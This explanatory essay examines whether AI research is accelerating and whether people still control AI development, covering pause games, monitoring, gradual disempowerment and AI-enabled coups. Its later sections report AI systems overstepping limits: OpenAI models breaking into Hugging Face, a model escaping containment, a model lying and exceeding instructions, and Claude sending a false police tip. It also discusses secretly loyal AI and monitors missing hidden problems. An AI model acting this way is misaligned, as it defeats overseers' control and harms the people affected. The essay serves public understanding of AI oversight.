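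Her figure is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but both are rough, and hers depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since written that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. If so, algorithms would have to improve only a little more than twice as fast, which would take four or five times the labour, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The two speeds would still differ greatly.

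### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

The strongest numerical evidence from another company is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code.

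*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

But this doesn't mean that OpenAI is progressing seven times as fast overall, because loss doesn't capture gains from the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of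 Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, so the earlier trend in loss understates how fast they were progressing.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a LessWrong user, suggests that the company failed for two years to train successfully on a larger scale, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. This would produce a sharp drop in loss without any help from AI, and the drop should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The user doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

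Measurement problems are a less likely explanation, though OpenAI admits that its sample is small and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the scores, but it made that change with GPT-4o in 2024, so the change can't easily explain a break in February 2026.

On 5 December, METR offered another explanation for why loss broke its earlier trend when two broader measures of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so a base model could become much better at prediction without a matching gain on tests.

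The day before, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. If loss kept falling at the new pace after the backlog was gone, that would be good evidence against the catching-up explanation.

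### Can AI do the research itself?

The tests that companies used to answer this question are becoming less useful. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" in August, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests. A test can't show how much a new model has improved if both it and its predecessor score near the maximum. METR also found in a capability update on 20 November that models were becoming harder to test while quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs.

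Models are also improving at vaguer tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. But people chose those tasks, so the result doesn't show whether Claude could decide for itself what to research.

In its May review, METR cited its own tests as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in key fields. It also noted that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

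Anthropic had stronger models by the autumn, but Brinsa writes that METR's assessment was still mainly about AI helping people, with early signs of more independent work in parts of model training. Such help can speed up research a great deal. A researcher who chooses good experiments can get much more done if AI runs them quickly, even if the AI would choose poor ones by itself.

### What might stop the acceleration?

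Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, describes the feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI provides more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if each gain in capability increases research effort by more than the next gain requires, but the acceleration fades if the increase is smaller than that.

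Computing power could limit the second step. Suppose a result takes one week of staff work and one week of waiting for an experiment to run. Even infinitely fast staff could then produce results only twice as often. In Cotra's model the limit is softer, because more labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. If staff worked ten times as fast, research would go 3.2 times as fast, and if they worked a hundred times as fast, it would go ten times as fast.

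Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strictest version of this bottleneck, because progress roughly doubled when labour grew faster but computing power did not. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some useful methods may also work only in much larger models, so researchers could not discover them without much larger training runs.

Research judgment is a different kind of limit. Anthropic says Claude is strong at carrying out specified experiments but has large gaps in deciding which ones are worth doing. If those gaps persist, AI will make engineering very cheap, but the pace of research will depend increasingly on a few people with good ideas. Scores on well-defined tests could keep rising quickly even if AI remained poor at choosing what to investigate. If the gaps close, human researchers will no longer limit the pace of research.

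Diminishing returns would slow progress more gradually. Cotra points out that a company moving twice as fast also uses up easy discoveries twice as fast. AI then has to provide more and more labour just to keep the new pace, because the number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate. If so, the speed-up would fade whenever the models stopped improving quickly as researchers.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

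Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. Recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

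### One leader or all of them?

METR studied one company, so its assessment can't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic may just be repeating what OpenAI did earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not begin to improve faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also about doubled.

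If AI coding agents had doubled the pace on top of the earlier doubling, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, but they are not. The simpler explanation is that each company sped up once, when it learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning. In that case, the acceleration came from a technique that rivals can copy and that helped Anthropic catch up.

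This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with its view that AI accounted for most of the acceleration a year later, but the evidence for that view is redacted. In 2027, a one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic's models improving at a steady, faster pace, while a growing contribution from AI should make the pace rise again.

So far, the leading developers seem to be speeding up together. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster within months of Anthropic's acceleration, and in October the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close. If they all accelerate equally, the leader stays the same number of months ahead, but each month represents more progress.

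A leader could pull away if its advantage came from AI it kept to itself. Anthropic's staff already use models that outsiders can't buy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies also use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their AI as outside users do. Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that it knows things that would help its rivals move faster. AI systems that do research need chips, so acceleration could also widen the gap between the United States and China more than the gaps among American companies.

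If the pace of AI progress doubled, a two-month lead would equal four months of progress at the old pace. The low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War is 20 years. For a two-month lead to equal that, AI would have to progress 120 times as fast as it used to. How soon that could happen depends on how quickly the pace doubles.

| If the pace doubles every | A two-month lead is worth 20 years in |
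|---|---|
| 12 months | Autumn 2032 |
| 6 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 3 months | Spring 2028 |

The table starts from METR's estimate for October 2026 and assumes that no bottleneck slows progress, which is a strong assumption when the pace is 120 times faster. It also assumes that progress in AI immediately becomes progress in weapons. If automation makes progress only two to three times faster, as in Davidson's more cautious case, a two-month lead would never amount to more than about a year of progress.

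Outsiders might also learn of a faster pace too late. METR did not publish its judgment about the models of 15 July until 5 November, almost four months later. At ten times the ordinary pace, a company would make three years of progress in that time.

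## If no AI system holds a decisive advantage, are humans in control of AI development?

Not necessarily. People can still shut down almost any AI system they can find, but that doesn't give anyone the power to stop or redirect AI development as a whole. The opposite view depends on an argument with three steps:

1. No AI system can overpower people.
2. So people can stop or redirect AI.
3. So the course of AI development is a human choice.

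The evidence supports the claim that no AI system can overpower people today, although METR's tests covered only four companies and ended in March. But to control AI development, people must also be able to see what developers are building, decide whether to redirect or stop it, and put that decision into effect.

To control AI development, humans have to be able to stop a system, agree to stop, and know enough to choose well. Anthropic can stop Claude by shutting down its own servers, but this would not stop OpenAI's or Moonshot's models. Stopping them all would take an agreement between rivals or a law that all of them had to obey. Even people who could agree might choose badly if they misunderstood what the systems could do.

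Each company can therefore stop its own AI models, but humanity may be unable to stop the whole industry. Separate human choices can also add up to a result that nobody chose, as when drivers who each control their own car end up in a traffic jam.

Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people have lost control if they can't exercise it in practice, even if they still have it on paper. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful agency and if competing powers are stable enough to let them build the institutions this requires. A race can therefore undermine human control even if every AI system follows its instructions.

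### Two developers who both continue

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause work on more capable models. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Both can switch off their own systems whenever they like, and no AI has done anything to stop them.

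Some statements by the leading companies fit this pattern. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown while the company keeps using AI to speed up its research. Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies to coordinate on pacing AI development. But a company that wanted to continue would also have reason to say it would slow down if others did, so these statements are weak evidence of what either company would do if its rivals offered to pause.

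The table also includes only the developers. If the public bears much of the danger, two developers could be content to continue even if most people wanted them to stop.

### Penalties, verification and shared beliefs

A penalty can change the result. Suppose a government fines any developer that continues, which lowers its payoff by 2 points. Continuing now yields 2 if the rival pauses and 0 if the rival continues, while pausing still yields 3 and 1, so both developers pause. If the government catches only some offenders, the fine multiplied by the chance of catching them has to exceed 1. A fine of 2 works if that chance is above one half, and a fine of 5 works if it is above one fifth. Such a penalty is much easier to arrange for two companies in one country than for an American company and a Chinese one.

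Verification lets each developer pause on condition that the other does too. It changes nothing without that condition, because a developer that can see its rival cheating still does better by continuing. Suppose the developers receive these payoffs every month, the pause would otherwise last two years, and each will resume work as soon as it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains one point for every month it goes unnoticed and loses one for every remaining month of the two years, so cheating benefits it only if it stays hidden for more than a year.

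A pause with a known end date is weaker, since a developer that cheats just before the end has little to lose. Very fast progress is a worse problem, because if a few months of secret development were enough to gain a decisive advantage, the cheater wouldn't care whether its rival resumed work.

The developers might also come to believe that continuing is dangerous for both of them. Suppose they think the danger takes 2 points from each of them if either or both continue.

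| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | -1, 2 |
| A continues | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

A now does best by pausing if B pauses and continuing if B continues. Both pausing and both continuing can therefore last, so A's choice depends on whether it trusts B to pause. A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If both put the loss from the danger at 4 points, a chance above 25% would be enough. But if only A believes in the danger, B still has its original reasons to continue, and A, expecting this, continues as well.

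This assumes that a second developer adds nothing to the danger. If each developer that continues takes 2 points from both of them, A does better by pausing even if B continues. So the case for continuing depends largely on whether a company is right to think that someone else would build the same dangerous system anyway.

Agreement gets harder with more developers. If each has a 90% chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep to it is 81% with two developers and 35% with ten.

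### Relying on AI to judge AI

People also need to know what they are deciding about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies. It proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide up their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. According to Kahn, OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

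Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, objects that both companies intend to hand as much of this work as possible to AI systems, which would eventually design and run the experiments while people read the results. Approving a plan without being able to check it is a choice only in a limited sense.

Suppose a research manager receives 2,000 reports a day from AI agents and has time to check 20 of them. If one report in 500 hides a serious problem, four such reports arrive every day. Random checks would find about one in 100 of them, or one every 25 days. The manager could use another AI to pick out suspicious reports, which would probably help a great deal. But if both systems had the same blind spot, perhaps because they were trained in similar ways, the second might miss the reports that most needed checking.

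People can reasonably claim to keep control of their lives while relying on doctors and engineers whose work they can't check, as long as the advice has a track record and they can get a second opinion from someone with different interests. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI research. A new model has little track record, and the companies that could give a second opinion are competitors who can't see the evidence.

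### AI systems that shape their successors

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task "could design even better machines". Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in this phrase is. The question is useful because today a company uses one model to help build another, rather than a model improving itself. The company's staff decide whether to train and release the new model.

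However, a model can influence its successor without planning to. Developers use models to write training data, grade answers and write the code that runs experiments. If a model slightly favors confident answers over honest ones when grading, the next model may learn that tendency and pass on a stronger version. If each generation lost 2% of some quality that people care about, too little for tests to detect, about a third of it would be gone after 20 generations. A developer would miss the change if it compared each new model only with the previous one, but could catch it by keeping an old model as a fixed reference.

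OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) sets out a plan that includes an automated AI researcher and ways for people to remain part of the improvement process. It says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, and that doing it carelessly could result in "humans losing practical control over AI development". Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is usually sceptical of such warnings, agrees with this one. He wrote in September that people can safely hand over many tasks while they still oversee the work between them, but that human control could break down in a closed loop with no people in it. He thinks regulators should focus on such loops rather than on how much computing power a developer uses.

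### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control even if every AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. People have influence through voting and consumer choice, but also because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

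In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People can buy what they want mostly because they are paid to work. If AI did the work instead, more of the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people wanted. The paper compares governments in this position to oil states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on them for taxes. Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove the chance that soldiers would refuse an order.

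Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a government steps in, it can solve the problem in one place but move it to another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence the rules. Anyone who held back from using AI would tend to lose out to those who used it, much like a developer that paused alone.

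If this is right, people could lose control without any AI system gaining a decisive advantage. They might even grow richer as they lost influence. In the worst case, AI operations would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds this scenario too mechanical. In his view, it includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people who organise, resist and change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict well before AI displaces everyone, perhaps because of what people expect AI to do rather than anything it has done.

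That is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth or inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they argue that it weakens over time. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Conflict could also make things worse, for example if a frightened government automated its police. The objection is therefore strongest for the near future, while people still have leverage.

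Humans have plenty of control now. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), cite American unemployment below 5% and average economic growth. Gradual disempowerment is a forecast of what may happen when AI can replace most workers, and these figures give no sign that humans have lost much influence this way so far.

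### When would it be too late?

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people can no longer change the outcome much. This could come years before an AI system took over.

In one scenario, a developer has safely confined a superhuman AI but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will build their own too soon for anyone to convince them of the danger. In another, fairly weak AI systems make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development, even though safety research is falling behind. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously.

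The example about money is the closest to the present. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press, which means many more investors now have a stake in rapid AI progress. But large industries have lost political fights before, and a public company's shareholders can lose a lot from an accident.

A point of no return depends on what people are able and willing to do. Two governments acting together might be able to stop an industry that no single company can. *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" version, in which people could still turn AI off but no longer have enough political will to do it. One commenter objects that political will comes and goes, so its absence today can't be a point of no return. The commenter is right unless something prevents the will from returning, such as an economy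 that would collapse without AI or a government that no longer needs public support.

The moment could pass without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo seems to think there is still time. In July 2026, he and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Their plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

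### Control by a few people

Even if people do control AI, it matters which people. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report in 2025 on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises it, says that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that established democracies are also at risk.

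Ordinary dictators need other people to fight and govern for them. *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could remove this check on their power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

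Cotra's scenario, in which an army depends on AI secretly loyal to a chief executive, combines two of these routes. The AI might also pass on its loyalty if the company used it to help build the next model. A single human would then control every system. The roughly 23% estimate for control by fewer than 25 people, which assumes that researchers solve alignment, is therefore compatible with AI that obeys perfectly.

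People plotting an AI-enabled coup would need AI good enough to replace their human accomplices, which does not exist yet. They would also have to trust it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters could hardly ask others to check the AI, so they would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. It also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These aims partly conflict, because having several strong developers makes it harder for one to dominate but also harder for all of them to agree on a limit. A single project would be easier to stop, but people would be much more tempted to take control of it.

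### The case that people will stay in control

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the best-known argument for optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that an AI system has only the power that people and institutions give it or fail to stop it from taking, so society can limit its power without limiting its capabilities.

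If no AI system holds a decisive advantage, control becomes a more ordinary problem. A company can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. The company doesn't have to approve every action or trust the model's values. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become this kind of supervision. They also expect businesses to want control, because uncontrolled AI makes costly mistakes.

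Some researchers think slow adoption will give people time. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption has continued to grow gradually. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026.

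They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, after the professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. One would expect a tie if both are near the limit of what anyone can predict. If AI pulls clearly ahead next year, the prediction will have failed.

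Their critics disagree mainly about self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the supposed limits. The project also produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The two groups published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but their predictions for the coming decades still differ greatly.

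Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main limits are outside the AI. Better software can't make a hospital change its procedures or a drug trial finish sooner. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs.

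Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is persuasive about hospitals, courts and most offices. It is weaker about AI companies, which adopt AI much faster than their customers do. They also say that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred during testing. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before customers had access to them. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

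They also defend human control over AI's effects more than over its development. They think rivals can match the best models within months, so restricting access would gain little time and require ever more government power. They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as by securing hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. If this worked, people could live safely with AI that nobody was able to stop. That would be a good outcome, but humans still wouldn't be choosing the course of AI development.

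### Technologies that societies restrained

Historical cases give some support to the view that societies can end a dangerous race. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and clothing factories, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm, like the penalty in the two-developer example. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and succeeded commercially, while Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. Public opposition held back nuclear power in many countries, even though governments raced to build nuclear weapons.

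In most of these cases, a single government had authority over the companies, and the harm was local and visible. The countries that restricted nuclear power did not fear that a neighbour would use its reactors to conquer them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although fear of a rival's weapons is one of the main reasons governments give for racing to develop AI.

Agreements between countries have a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join was costly, and industry developed substitutes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

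Scientists have sometimes paused their research voluntarily. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in February 1975. The researchers knew one another, and few of them had much money at stake.

Controls on software have been less effective. In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict encryption and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Kapoor and Narayanan note that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions. The encryption methods were public, so anyone could copy them.

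AI is partly like the chemicals and partly like the encryption. Training the best models takes large data centres that inspectors could find, and only a few companies make the chips. But the ideas that make training more efficient leave no such trace. If better algorithms account for most of the recent progress, as Kaplan says, inspectors who counted only chips could miss much of what a developer was doing.

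## What control have companies and governments exercised?

In the second half of 2026, people repeatedly stopped frontier AI work, most clearly when companies stopped their own. Between July and September, OpenAI interrupted training twice, slowed work on one model and cancelled the release of another. Each time, it resumed or released a successor within weeks, while its rivals kept working. Governments investigated companies, drafted laws and held talks, but companies mostly decided for themselves when to stop.

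### OpenAI's pauses

| Start | Reason | What OpenAI stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Late September | A model had got out of its training environment | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | About four weeks |
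| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and went beyond its instructions | The release planned for October | Permanent |

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

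The August slowdown came before Astra had caused any known harm. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous abilities, requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra within five weeks.

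OpenAI's September pause followed a failed automatic shutdown. On 20 September, an internal model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff then took two and a half hours to end the run by hand. Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff should pause a run after a serious security alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

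In November, OpenAI said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is a big improvement if it works, but the 35 seconds don't include the time staff need to decide to give the instruction, or to find out that an automatic shutdown has failed.

OpenAI halted training about five days after the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not resume training the model that had escaped and planned to start again with a new one.

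During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly finished. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model. It would also go beyond what people had asked without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. That improvement would have made the model valuable, but a model that exceeds its instructions is most dangerous when it works without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a better Astra.

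OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Under its framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who can stop a model are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue.

They gave up time and computing power that could have helped them compete. The two training pauses lasted up to six weeks in total, when the leading American developers were only weeks or months apart. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which a less careful rival could use for something else. Yet OpenAI remained among the leaders. This is fairly good evidence that a frontier developer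 can pause for a month and remain competitive, but it doesn't show that one could pause for a year.

### Anthropic's calls for a slowdown

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued in its new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. In June, according to Axios, the company called for a global pause in a blog post about self-improving AI.

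Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued for a slower pace, notably in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call to slow down so that safeguards could catch up. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as it had been before October 2025.

Anthropic's conduct is consistent with its argument if the main danger is being the only one to stop, as in the example of two developers who both continue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If governments are that slow, a company that keeps developing AI while it waits for them to organise a slowdown may make a great deal of progress first.

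Anthropic has accepted some limits without waiting for others to act. In April, it kept Mythos Preview off general sale. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But the suspension came about three months after Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it applied only to testing, so training and sales could continue.

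### Pressure from employees

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers (1,134, according to Constantin) signed a letter asking for the capacity to pace automated AI research. The signers presumably think the industry lacks the capacity to slow down. The letter did not bind their employers, though by September OpenAI's management was asking for something similar.

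Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention to the danger. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

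These warnings may have had some effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's more cautious attitude to former researchers' warnings, resignations and reports of agents escaping their test environments. At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. The effects of the resignations and the security failures are difficult to separate, since the security failures gave OpenAI reason to slow down anyway.

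On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If enough left, they could slow a company that could not replace them, though this effect would weaken as AI does more of the research. The companies would also lose some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release, or to notice a runaway model and stop it manually.

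### What Washington has done

In 2023, President Biden ordered AI developers to report on their largest training runs to the US government. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, which shows how easily one president can undo another's rules when Congress has not made them law.

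By August 2026, the Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release. It had briefed some companies, but Axios found that many basic questions were still unsettled, including how long a review would take and who would have access to the models. When OpenAI decided that month to delay Astra, it voluntarily told the administration.

Trump has opposed a general slowdown. In September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on government websites, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for a slowdown at the time.

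Other parts of the government have used powers they already had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News. The FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The Senate also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

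A subpoena legally requires a company only to provide information. The FTC's investigation could eventually have a larger effect, since Anthropic has said it might bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. For now, the investigation gives officials a way to learn what has already happened inside a company, which they would need to know to regulate it well.

### Bills that are not yet law

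Congress had not passed any of the major bills on frontier AI by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

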